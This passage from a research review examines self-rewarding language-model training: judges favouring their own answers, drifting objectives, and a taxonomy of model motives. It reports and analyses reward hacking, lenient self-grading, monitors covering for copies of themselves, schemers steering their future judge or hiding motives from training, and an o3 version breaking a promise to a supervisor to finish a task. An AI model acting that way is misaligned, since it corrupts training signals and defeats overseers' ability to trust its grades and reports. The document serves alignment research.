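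Newer models differ in whether they favour their own answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on pairs of answers to which two outside judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had given nearly equal scores. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in both presentation orders 74% of the time, compared with a baseline of 43% from pairs written by others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time, against a baseline of 42%. Because the outside judges' tastes define equal quality, some of the apparent self-preference may be disagreement with those judges.

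The choice of measure can reverse the result for a single model. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found self-preference in every judge it tested. One of them, Terra, scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5. Yet it ranked its own answer above 93.7% of the competing answers, because it marked those down even more.

#### Rubrics with yes-or-no criteria

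In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested whether breaking an evaluation into simple criteria leaves less room for favouritism. They used criteria that a program can check, such as whether a text contains commas or whether code passes a test. They looked only at criteria that an answer had failed, and compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models.

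On the coding tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failures. The ratio was about 6 for gpt-oss-120B, 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3-235B. Stronger models may make subtler mistakes that any judge would miss, so Pombal and colleagues also compared answers of similar difficulty. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands but fell to zero in the easiest. Overall, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so even a very large ratio can come from a small share of them. On the writing instructions, most ratios were just above 1, and only two models showed a clear bias.

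The effect on overall scores can still be large. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by people to grade medical conversations, after adjusting for each judge's usual strictness, GPT-5 scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than the majority verdict of five other judges did. Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher. A majority vote among several judges reduced self-preference but did not remove it. Pombal and colleagues expect the bias to speed up reward hacking when rubric scores serve as rewards, but they did not train any models to test this.

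#### Style, belief and labels

A judge may prefer its own answers because it recognises their style or because it agrees with them. Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, separated these explanations using reading-comprehension questions. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to recognise the answer as its own and less likely to prefer it when it was wrong, so style contributes to the preference.

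They then had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. They expected self-preference to fall further, but it rose. With no difference in style, the judge favoured the answer it agreed with.

Agreement of this kind is a problem for self-rewarding because the policy and the judge share the same beliefs. If a model believes something false, its judge will tend to prefer answers that repeat the falsehood. Sharpening and majority votes also reinforce whatever the model already favours. Changing the wording can't remove this bias, and Mahbub and Feng argue that eliminating it completely would require verdicts that don't depend on the judge's beliefs.

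Judges also respond to being told who wrote an answer. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models choose sets of story elements from a fixed list and then judge the selections, which removed any difference in writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and strictness and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores.

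Judges scored a selection 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when the prompt described it as their own than when the prompt attributed it to another language model. The effect was the same whether or not the label was true, and all ten judges showed it. With research proposals, the label raised overall scores by about 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but slightly lowered scores for feasibility.

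The judging prompt that Yuan and colleagues used does not say who wrote the answer. A prompt that asks a model to grade "your answer" might lead it to add a bonus of this kind, but if every candidate got the same bonus, their ranking would not change.

### When to expect self-approval

A model is most likely to learn to approve of itself when the grade it gives its own answer is the reward and training also credits it for giving that grade. The update then pushes grades up directly, and the model stays accurate only if it was already good at the task and nothing disturbs it. Rewards based on agreement among the model's own answers can fail just as completely in long runs. One model trained on majority votes ended up answering 0 to every question.

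When only answers receive credit, the risk depends on how often the model is wrong and how often the judge accepts its wrong answers. Zhou proposes multiplying these two rates before training to get a risk score, the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. For Qwen3-4B with short answers, the score is about $0.79 \times 0.65 = 0.51$. Llama-3.1-8B, as both policy and judge, initially accepted only 13% of its wrong answers, and self-play inflated its acceptance rate less.

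The score ranks risks but does not predict the outcome of a particular run. Zhou also trained Gemma-3-12B as its own judge with five random seeds. In three runs, acceptance rose by 16 to 21 points with no clear change in accuracy. In the other two, it did not rise. A developer who trained the model only once could easily have seen no rise and concluded that the method was safe.

Partial self-approval is harder to notice because the model does improve. In meta-rewarding, the judge grew more lenient while the answers got better by outside measures, so its scores overstated a real gain.

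The original self-rewarding experiment showed no clear sign that the model learned to approve of itself, since its answering and judging both improved by outside measures. But Yuan and colleagues left open whether reward hacking can occur in their framework. In later experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the outcome depended on how accurate the judge was at the start.

There should be little or no self-approval when a generous verdict earns no reward, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. But that method, like Zhou's answer-first judge, does not protect against errors that the policy and its checker share.

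### Approval as an outcome and as a goal

None of these experiments shows that a model wants its own approval, in the sense of having approval as a goal that guides what it does. Training can lead a model to approve of its own outputs without giving it that goal, because an update that makes high grades more likely has that effect whether or not the model represents its reward.

Self-approval can appear even without training. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 problems and judge them. With one candidate per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points higher than the share of programs that passed the hidden tests. When the judge could select from all 16, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate of the selected programs rose only from 27% to 29%. The weights never changed, so the model could not have acquired a new goal, and the gap grew because the selection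 favored candidates that a lenient judge liked.

The terms used in this research can suggest more than the measurements support. Roytburg and colleagues call the bias "narcissism", though they question how large it is. Yang and colleagues call judges "Machiavellian" if they can recognise quality but favour their own answers, and describe this behaviour as strategic. Their data show which answers the judges chose, but a judge that shares the writer's mistaken beliefs could make the same choices without any strategy.

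Africa and Ting raise the possibility that a model that understood its situation might inflate its grades even if they had no effect on its reward, for example to influence whether developers deploy it. They did not test this. Inflated grades alone would be poor evidence for it, because their models already overrated their own summaries by 0.55 when the grades did not affect their reward.

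## What counts as the specified objective when the judge changes

Before asking whether a model pursues the goal its training specified, we need to know what that goal was. With a frozen judge, the goal is fairly clear, because the judge would score any given answer the same way throughout training. When the judge changes, an answer that earned reward in one round may not earn it in the next, and there are several candidates for the specified objective.

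### What the definition holds fixed

Carlsmith defines the specified goal as whatever the reward process rewards in training and would reward in counterfactual situations where the process stays the same and nobody tampers with it. Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely for any feedback that training turns into updates, so the definition covers both DPO's preference pairs and GRPO's scores.

Suppose a near-perfect version of RLHF rewarded a model exactly to the degree that it was helpful, harmless and honest. Those three qualities would be the specified goal, and the people and reward model assessing them would be part of the reward process. Carlsmith is therefore wary of treating human approval as the specified goal, and prefers to treat whatever the humans are approving of as the goal.

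Carlsmith doubts that there is a single specified goal, because the goal depends on what we count as the reward process. A changing judge makes this problem hard to avoid. We could hold fixed the judge from one round, but then each round may specify a different goal. Or we could hold fixed the whole training procedure, including the updates to the judge, but then the same response can be rewarded early and penalised later.

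Two of Carlsmith's distinctions about what a reward-seeking model might care about also help sort the candidates. One is between a fixed reward process and a changeable one. A model trained in 2023 might want to act in ways that the 2023 reward process would score highly, even after developers replace that process, or in ways that score highly under whatever process is in use. Carlsmith thinks the second is more likely, because a model that still aims at the old process loses reward wherever the new one differs.

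The other distinction is between a concrete process, which actually runs, and a "platonic" one, such as what a hypothetical panel of evaluators would think. In Carlsmith's example, the 2023 process is platonic by 2024 because nobody can run it any more. Language-model judges are easier to preserve, since a developer who saves the weights and the judging prompt can run an old judge on new answers.

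### An illustration: a judge that comes to favour length

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the judge in round $t$ gives answer $y$ the score

$$J_t(y) = c(y) + w_t\,\ell(y),$$

where $c$ is correctness from 0 to 10, $\ell$ is length in hundreds of words, and the weight $w_t$ grows each round. Answer A has a correctness of 8 and is 100 words long. Answer B has a correctness of 6 and is 500 words long.

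| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on length | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Score of A | 8.2 | 8.4 | 8.8 |
| Score of B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.0 |

A's lead over B is $2 - 4w_t$, so B scores higher once the weight $w_t$ passes 0.5. The first two rounds train the policy toward A and the third trains it toward B, so it is unclear which answer the training specified.

Longer answers alone would not show that this had happened in a real run, because a judge with a constant preference for length could also push the policy toward longer answers in every round. The growth in answer length that Yuan and colleagues reported fits either explanation.

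### The current judge's score

The simplest candidate is whatever the current judge scores highly, which in the illustration means A for two rounds and then B. It suits GRPO with a live shared-weight judge, where the current scores determine each update. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* also describes training this way, with a separate objective for each round:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathcal{J}^{t}_{\text{policy}}(\theta;\phi_t^{\star}) \quad \text{where} \quad \phi_t^{\star} \in \arg\max_{\phi}\; \mathcal{J}^{t}_{\text{evaluator}}(\phi;\theta_{t-1}).$$

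Here $\theta$ is the policy and $\phi$ is the judge, which first adapts to the previous policy. The formula contains no objective for the whole run.

If the judge's current score defines the objective, the judge can't get worse at measuring it. A judge that starts giving every answer full marks has simply changed the objective. Strictly, the score is also part of the reward process, so Carlsmith's specified goal would have to be the feature of an answer that earns the score, such as a particular mix of correctness and length.

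Adding up the scores from every round creates another problem. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study AI systems that can change the preferences of the people they serve. In one example, a system can show a user, Bob, conspiracy theories. Bob rates the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. Over three or more steps, a system that maximises the total of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him.

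If we add up the scores that each round's judge gives, the total could be highest when training makes the judge more generous. Self-rewarding training does not maximise this total, because each round treats its judge as fixed. But if we called the total the specified objective, a model that learned to rate its own responses highly would count as successful.

### The fixed rubric text

Self-rewarding and meta-rewarding use the same written rubric in every round, so the specified objective could be the rubric itself. A judge whose scores drift would then be misapplying a fixed standard. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, for example, the judge came to score the same answers higher, so on this reading at least one version of the judge must have applied the rubric wrongly.

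The rubric's text does not settle every case, however. Its fourth point requires a comprehensive answer and its fifth rules out extraneous information, so whether a 500-word answer is comprehensive or padded depends on the reader. In the illustration, a rubric that covered only correctness would favour A, but one that also required thoroughness could be compatible with any of the three weights. We could appeal to how an ideal reader would apply the rubric, but nobody can run that process.

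Other schemes have no constant rubric. *EvoRubrics* (2026) updates its rubric generator and its policy in the same training step, and the criteria become finer as the policy improves. Rewards based on log-probability or majority votes don't use a rubric.

### The human preferences in the seed data

If a run starts from human rankings, its objective might be the preferences those rankings express. We could then evaluate a change in the judge by whether its agreement with human rankings rose or fell. By that standard, the judge that Yuan and colleagues trained improved slightly in both self-rewarding rounds.

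But the rankings cover a finite set of answers, and many scoring rules can reproduce them. If every ranked pair in the illustration contained two answers of equal length, all three judges would fit the human data equally well and still disagree about A and B. The human data in the self-rewarding experiment were also limited, since people supplied only the order of the answers.

We could extend the preferences to new answers by asking what the same people would choose. That is another platonic process, and it would tie the objective to their views at one moment. Carroll and colleagues call this risk "reward lock-in". They imagine a therapy chatbot that learns a user's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, then encourages those patterns even though he might later have come to question them. Under this candidate objective, any improvement on the original raters' judgement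 would count as an error, although one of the aims of self-rewarding was to go beyond human judgement.

### The point where policy and judge stop changing

Since the policy and the judge affect each other, the objective might be the state they settle into. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) analyses a similar loop, in which predictions change what they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges a higher interest rate, which makes a default more likely.

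Let $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ be the distribution of outcomes $Z$ when a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and let $\ell$ now be the model's loss. The model is performatively stable if

$$\theta_{\mathrm{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\mathrm{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

In other words, retraining the model on the outcomes it produces gives back the same model.

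A model can be stable without having the lowest loss. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a coin toss, and its prediction shifts the coin's bias. When $\mu = \varepsilon = 0.2$ in their notation, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, which is exactly right. The model with the lowest loss predicts 83% when the true chance is 77%. It is overconfident, but its prediction pushes the coin further toward heads, which makes the result easier to predict.

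Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, apply the idea to rewards that depend on the policy. If $V_{\pi}^{\pi'}$ is the total reward from following policy $\pi'$ in the environment that policy $\pi$ produces, then $\pi$ is stable when

$$\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi'} V_{\pi}^{\pi'}.$$

Treating the stable point of training as the specified objective fits a shared-weight judge, whose scores depend on the policy's current weights. It fits a co-trained judge less well, because that judge's scores also depend on its own training history. On this view, drift would be movement toward the stable point.

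With log-probability rewards, which produce the sharpening described earlier, every deterministic policy is stable. Suppose a policy always answers $y_0$. That answer has a log-probability of 0, and every other answer has $-\infty$. Under these scores, any policy that sometimes gives another answer has an average reward of $-\infty$, so the best response is to keep giving $y_0$.

The argument works for any $y_0$, right or wrong, so the criterion selects no particular answer. With 100 questions and three possible answers to each, all $3^{100}$ deterministic policies are stable. A policy that divides its probability equally among several answers is stable too, although the sharpening update would amplify any small imbalance.

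Choosing the stable policy with the highest reward doesn't help. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) criticises earlier work for settling for stable policies instead of optimal ones. But under log-probability rewards, a policy's average reward for its own answers is

$$\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\log\pi(y\mid x) \;\le\; 0,$$

and every deterministic policy reaches the maximum of 0.

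In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) conclude that the starting model largely determines where training ends for a wide range of rewards based on a model's confidence or on agreement among its answers. If we call that end point the specified objective, the training specified whatever the model already preferred. Their analysis excludes general self-rewarding methods, so the result does not directly apply to prompted judges.

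A similar problem affects self-rewarding with DPO. In *CREAM*, Wang and colleagues describe it as alternating between choosing the labels that best fit the current weights and choosing the weights that best fit those labels. For a given set of answers, both steps lower the same loss, but this does not fix the objective, because reversing every label and every preference of the model leaves the preference part of the loss unchanged. The full loss also includes a term for imitating the seed answers, which could favour one ranking over its reverse, but Wang and colleagues train on that term only at the start.

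There may also be no stable point to reach. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and outcomes respond only weakly to the model. A later overview, *Performative Prediction* (2023), gives the condition as $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the strength of that response, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss and $\beta$ measures how fast its slope can change. Without such conditions, retraining may never settle. Neural network training does not generally meet them, and self-rewarding runs usually stop after a few rounds.

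### What the developers intended

Held-out evaluations partly indicate what developers want. If the developers' intent defines the objective, a change in the judge is good when it improves results on these evaluations and bad when it worsens them. This view suits anchored systems such as VeriFine, where developers can correct the judge in response to outside measurements.

The training process can reward something developers don't want. If they want short answers and it rewards long ones, Carlsmith's definition makes length part of the specified goal. If the specified goal were defined as whatever developers intend, they could never specify the wrong one. We can check whether an evaluation helped specify the goal by asking whether a different result would have changed the training. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, Claude 2's comparisons helped specify the goal because they helped decide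 when to stop each round, while the held-out human rankings had no effect on training.

Evaluations can also disagree. In the comparison run for *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, the researchers tried three settings of the length rule in the last round of self-rewarding:

| Strength of the length rule ($\rho$) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (off) | 36.1% | 34.7% |
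| 0.1 | 35.4% | 35.5% |
| 0.3 | 32.0% | 35.8% |

The two measures rank the settings in opposite orders. The differences in the length-controlled rate are small, but a developer still has to decide how much length should matter before either measure can represent the intended objective.

Carroll and colleagues call the reward function chosen as the correct one a "privileged reward", and argue that the mathematics of a problem may not determine which function to choose. In the illustration, the third judge looks corrupted because it gives growing weight to length. If the same numbers measured supporting evidence instead, it might look like the best of the three.

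### Where successive judges agree

None of these candidates suits every scheme. Within a particular run, though, the objective is determinate for a pair of answers if every judge that labelled training data would put them in the same order. If those judges disagree, the objective is indeterminate for that pair, because training pushed, or would have pushed, in different directions at different times.

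If the illustration included an answer C with a correctness of 3 and a length of 100 words, all three judges would place it below both A and B. The training would therefore specify that A and B are better than C, but not which of A and B is better.

Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. One of their proposed solutions accepts a policy only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under all those functions. Sometimes doing nothing is the only policy that qualifies. Similarly, if successive judges agree on few pairs, training specified very little. The analogy is limited because a person's new preferences may deserve respect, whereas a developer can discard a new judge without wronging anyone.

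A developer could measure agreement as follows:

1. Before training, store a set of prompts with several answers to each.
2. Have every judge that labels training data rank the stored answers.
3. Count the pairs that all the judges put in the same order.
4. Have one judge rank the set twice, to estimate how much disagreement comes from chance.

Comparing each judge only with the next can miss slow drift. If each update reverses the judge's preference on 2% of the pairs, ten updates could reverse as many as 20%. Counting reversals also misses changes in the spacing of scores, which can affect GRPO even when the ranking stays the same.

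*CREAM* reports the closest published figures for text. It uses Kendall's $\tau$ to compare how successive models ranked five answers to each prompt, where 1 means the rankings are identical and −1 means they are opposite.

| Models compared | Method | Kendall's $\tau$ | Prompts with the same best and worst answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 and M2 | Plain self-rewarding | −0.22 | 3% |
| M1 and M2 | CREAM | 0.46 | 19% |
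| M2 and M3 | Plain self-rewarding | −0.08 | 12% |
| M2 and M3 | CREAM | 0.84 | 59% |

With plain self-rewarding, M1 and M2 ordered only 39% of the pairs the same way. Two random rankings would share the same best and worst answers on 5% of prompts, so the earlier model would almost never have chosen the same training pair. By this measure, plain self-rewarding specified very little about these answers. The figures are only a rough guide, because the models scored answers by DPO's implicit reward and the researchers did not use one stored set throughout.

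Wang and colleagues argue instead that such disagreement need not mean the objective has changed, because training noise can tip the judge's preference either way when two answers are about equally good. This probably explains some of the disagreement, and it would be harmless if the answers did not really differ in quality. But unrelated noise should give an average $\tau$ near 0, so the −0.22 suggests that something systematic also reversed the rankings. A developer can look for a pattern in the reversals. If the judge nearly always switches to the longer answer, as in the illustration, its standard has probably changed.

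The gap that Chen and Pan tracked between the current judge and its locked copy measures disagreement during training. The two judges were identical when the copy was locked, so any bias they shared then cancels out, and the gap reflects only later changes. In the median run of their fixed-pair test, the loss of AUC means that at least 18% of comparisons changed order.

Agreement doesn't show that the judges are right. Chen and Pan describe the locked copy as a stationary reference, not a measure of quality. A frozen judge always agrees with itself, so its objective is fully defined even when the policy exploits its mistakes.

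### Do the developers' anchors settle the matter?

One objection is that the objective was determinate all along if developers supplied an external anchor, such as human-ranked answers. A judge that contradicts the human ranking is then wrong, however many other judges agree with it. DynamicRubric offers some support for this view, since only the ranked anchor answers determine which direction counts as better in its judge's training objective.

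This reply works for the answers that the anchor covers, but it leaves the ranking of other answers open. Suppose the developers in the illustration state that A is better than B. That limits the weight on length to less than 0.5, which rules out the third judge but not the first two. Now consider an answer D, with a correctness of 7 and 500 words. The first judge scores A at 8.2 and D at 8.0, while the second scores A at 8.4 and D at 9.0. Both judges satisfy the anchor but disagree about whether A or D is better. DynamicRubric's proof does not resolve this disagreement, because it assumes that a judge's accuracy on the anchor answers carries over to the policy's own answers.

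Developers can narrow the gap by collecting labels where the judges disagree. A human ranking of A and D would rule out either the first judge or the second, but another comparison with C would rule out neither. Chen and Pan's drift trigger applies a similar idea to images.

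## Classifying the motives of a model trained on its own judgements

Carlsmith's classes separate models by what they do when pursuing the specified goal, the reward and future power would require different actions. In ordinary training, some of these cases arise because the judge's preferences differ from the model's. When the model is its own judge, its standards and its rewards come from the same weights, so they conflict less often. The classes are still distinct, but training gives less evidence of which one a model belongs to.

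### Motives that look alike during training

Suppose a self-rewarding model explains the tides in a numbered list, and its judge gives the list full marks under a rubric that includes clear organisation. The model may have written a list because it considers lists good explanations, because it expected the judge to reward one, or because the rubric includes organisation. The answer and the reward are the same in all three cases.

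A separate judge that gave lists low scores would eventually show whether a model that writes them is following its own standards or seeking reward. A model following its own standards would lose reward, and training would push it toward the judge's preferences. A model that judges itself applies much the same preferences when interpreting the rubric as when writing, so this correction may never happen.

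In the SCIR experiments, however, Mistral-7B's prompted verdicts and its implicit DPO reward favoured different answers in about half of all pairs. "Good by the model's own lights" can therefore mean either what the model tends to write or what it approves when asked to judge.

A model that acts on its own standards is a training saint if we take those standards to be the objective that training specified. If we take the objective to be the rubric instead, and the model reads the rubric differently from how its developers meant it, the model has some other goal. Reward-seekers are easier to classify because they aim for a high score, whatever the score measures.

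### What each motive predicts

The motives can be told apart only in situations where they would lead to different behaviour, and the table lists four of these. Its entries are inferred from the definitions, not taken from experiments, and they assume a model that has a single motive and understands its situation. "Reward beyond the episode" includes reward that other copies of the model receive.

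| What the model is after | Another model becomes the judge | The model compares its answer with a rival's better one | Judging earns a separate reward for accuracy | The model can influence its future judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality by its own standards | Writes as before | Picks the rival's, if it can see that it is better | Applies its own standards, even at a cost in reward | At most, tries to preserve its standards |
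| Meeting the rubric | Writes as before | Picks the rival's, if it meets the rubric better | Applies the rubric, even at a cost in reward | At most, makes the judge more faithful to the rubric |
| Reward on the episode | Writes what the new judge likes | Picks its own only if that raises reward on the current episode | Judges accurately | Does nothing, unless it pays within the episode |
| Reward beyond the episode | Writes what the new judge likes | Picks its own | Is lenient when other episodes gain more than this one loses | Makes the judge more generous |
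| Power later (schemer) | Writes what the new judge likes, as long as that helps its plan | Picks whichever answer helps its plan | Judges accurately where leniency might be noticed | Makes the judge favour answers that preserve its goals |

Replacing the judge distinguishes models motivated by scores from models motivated by quality or the rubric. But a model motivated by scores may still fail to adapt because it doesn't know what the new judge rewards, and a self-rewarded model has had little practice predicting another judge's scores. A developer could check by asking the model to predict the new judge's verdicts.

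The comparison with a rival is the weakest of the four tests. A model may pick its own worse answer because it makes the same mistake in judging that it made in answering, and Roytburg and colleagues found that this kind of error accounted for most of the self-preference in earlier studies. Rewarding judging separately is more informative, because the model then loses reward for lenient judgements.

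### Which actions share a reward

Whether a reward-seeker has any reason to favour its own answers depends on where one episode ends and the next begins. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Mallen treats an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, and points out that it need not match a single conversation. If developers train a model to check its own work for mistakes and reward the checking separately, the checking is a different episode from the work, even if both appear in one transcript. Actions from several transcripts can also belong to one episode if they earn a joint reward.

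On this definition, a model that cares only about reward on the current episode has no reason to judge an answer leniently when its judging earns a separate reward. The answer's reward belongs to another episode, even though the same weights wrote the answer. A model that cares about reward beyond the episode does have a reason to be lenient, because a generous verdict increases the reward of another copy of itself.

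In Africa and Ting's self-grading, the answer and the grade share one reward, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker should give itself full marks. DeepSeekMath-V2 also gives the proof and the self-assessment a joint reward, but the formula rewards accuracy, so the same motive should produce honest assessments. In plain self-rewarding, verdicts earn no reward after the seed training, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker would be indifferent between them and would presumably follow whatever judging habits it already had.

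Leniency alone is poor evidence that a model is loyal to other copies of itself. In Meta-Rewarding, the meta-judge came to prefer the higher score almost every time, so a model that wanted only the reward for its current judgement would score generously without caring what happened to the answer.

Mallen makes a similar argument about monitors, which are models that watch another model for misbehaviour. A reward-on-the-episode seeker watching a copy of itself is unlikely to cover for it, because silence brings the monitor no benefit and risks a low reward. Mallen expects this to fail if the misbehaviour is too subtle for developers to recognise, so that the monitor expects no reward for reporting it, or if the copy persuades the monitor to stay silent, for instance by promising to reward it after taking control. Subtle misbehaviour poses the same problem for judges, because a separate reward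 for accuracy discourages leniency only where developers can find out which verdicts are accurate.

Such a model could also pursue something other than reward. Mallen uses "fitness-seekers" for a wider family of models that pursue something close to being selected by training. A return-on-the-action seeker pursues only strong reinforcement of its current action. It behaves just like a reward-on-the-episode seeker when a single reward arrives at the end of an episode, as is usual for language models. An influence-seeker tries to keep shaping the model's behaviour, even if that means giving up reward.

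A self-judging model would score answers differently depending on which of these motives it had. A judge that cared about raw scores would give every answer full marks. Under GRPO, equal scores produce no reinforcement, so a judge seeking influence would do better to give the highest scores to the answers most like its own behaviour. A developer who looked only for rising scores would miss this favouritism.

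One experiment comes close to the case where a verdict has its own reward but nothing depends on its accuracy. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, with GRPO on prompts that mostly concerned the model itself. After each answer, the model chose that answer's reward, a number from 0 to 9. The rating reply earned its own reward only for containing a valid number, so a reward-on-the-episode seeker would have no reason to prefer a 9 to a 2 while rating.

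In half of the runs, the rating prompt told the model that it was in training and could use the chance to shape itself. High ratings don't need to be explained by reward-seeking or any other motive acquired during the run, because the model already tended to give them before training. When simply asked to rate its answers at that stage, it gave a single number in only 71 of 248 replies, but 42 of those numbers were 9s.

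### Reward on this episode or beyond it

A 2026 forecast on the forum LessWrong considers near-future models that seek reward for its own sake. It gives a 55% chance that such a model would care only about the current episode and a 45% chance that it would care about reward beyond it. The 45% is made up of 25% for models that would hide this motive to protect it from training and 20% for models that would not. These are tentative personal estimates, so the reasons behind them matter more than the numbers.

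The main reason to expect on-episode motives is that training episodes may affect one another. Suppose a model earns reward for completing a task and then, in a separate episode, for honestly confessing how it did so. A model that cared about reward in both episodes might hide a trick so it could keep using it, and would then lose reward for the confession. Training would therefore weaken its motive to seek reward across episodes. The change needed may be small, since the model would still seek reward, but only in the current episode. The forecast also assumes that near-future models will not be good at protecting their motives from training.

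Training texts usually refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual. Training a model to have a consistent character may strengthen that idea. A model that starts to seek reward may therefore count every copy's reward as its own. Models with wider motives also have a reason to pass safety evaluations, because they care about what happens after deployment.

Self-judging changes this balance according to what leniency costs. Let $\delta$ be the reward a judge loses by being lenient, $g$ the reward the answer gains, and $w$ how much the judge cares about the answer's reward compared with its own. Leniency is worthwhile when

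$$w\,g > \delta.$$

A reward-on-the-episode seeker has $w = 0$ and is never lenient when leniency would lower its reward for the episode. In plain self-rewarding, $\delta$ is also 0, because the model receives no reward for its verdict. A model that cares at all about other episodes then has a reason to be lenient, and training does not directly penalise leniency. Rewarding the judge separately for accuracy raises $\delta$, which either weakens the model's concern for other episodes or teaches it to act on that concern only where checks against the outside standard can't reveal the leniency.

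Carlsmith does not count a model that wants reward over all time as a reward-on-the-episode seeker. He counts it as a schemer if that desire leads it to perform well in training in order to gain power later. In the forecast, the schemer description fits the models that hide their motives (25%) better than those that do not (20%).

### Measuring reward-seeking with opposite beliefs

A model that does what its developers intend and one that does what its grader rewards behave alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes them by changing what a model believes about its grader, and defines reward-seeking as the degree to which those beliefs affect the model's behaviour.

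The researchers fine-tune the model on synthetic documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers, written as though a claim about the grader's preference were true. They don't state the preference in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise a test. Each claim needs about 4,600 documents.

One claim on its own would give an ambiguous result. Suppose the documents state that the grader likes list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and the model starts using them. It may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. Højmark and colleagues saw this kind of inference in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must endorse the law, and adopted them. The full method therefore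 sets two parties against each other:

1. One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader $G$ prefers a feature $f$ and another party $D$, such as users, prefers the opposite, $\neg f$.
2. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. Both copies do the same tasks, and the researchers record the rate $R$ at which $f$ appears.
4. The difference between the copies is the measure of reward-seeking:

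$$R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. For their main results on coding style, the researchers compare the log-odds of the two rates, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move.

They applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its work. The documents described either a grader that rewarded finishing the task and leaders who wanted honesty, or a grader that rewarded honesty and leaders who wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

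| Version of o3 | Grader said to reward finishing the task | Grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version broke its promise at nearly the same rate before it had seen any documents, so the large gap comes mainly from how much its behaviour improved when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. The gap also widened on neutral matters of coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on two of the four main coding evaluations and mixed on the other two.

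As a check, the researchers tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to exploit their graders. The average shift toward the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The researchers also trained three models to please a known party. The method identified the right party in most cases, but the model trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training and to gpt-oss-120b's existing leaning toward the grader. A change between two versions of a model is therefore better evidence than a gap measured in one version.

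It is not yet clear how general the effect is. Meinke, one of the researchers behind the method, considers current models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking (*Alex Meinke's Shortform*, 2026). But vigji did not find the effect when trying to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026).

Meinke also distinguishes reward-seeking from reward-hacking, which is earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. A game-playing program that drove a boat in circles to collect points was reward-hacking, though it had no concept of reward. A model that avoids a cheat only because it expects the grader to notice is reward-seeking but not reward-hacking. The policies in Zhou's self-play experiments were reward-hacking, since they learned to produce wrong answers that their judge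 accepted, but the results do not show that the policies reasoned about the judge.

### When the grader is the model

None of the models that Højmark and colleagues tested had trained on its own judgements, and Olmo's reinforcement learning used rewards that a program can verify. The method would be meaningless on a self-rewarded model, because the model is its own grader and any belief about the grader would also be a belief about itself.

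A model might learn from documents that its grader, a copy of itself, prefers double quotation marks in code. If the model then starts using them, it may be seeking reward, but it may also have learned that it is the kind of model that likes double quotes and be acting on its own taste. A test where users prefer single quotes can't distinguish these motives, because following the grader's preference and following its own would both mean using double quotes.

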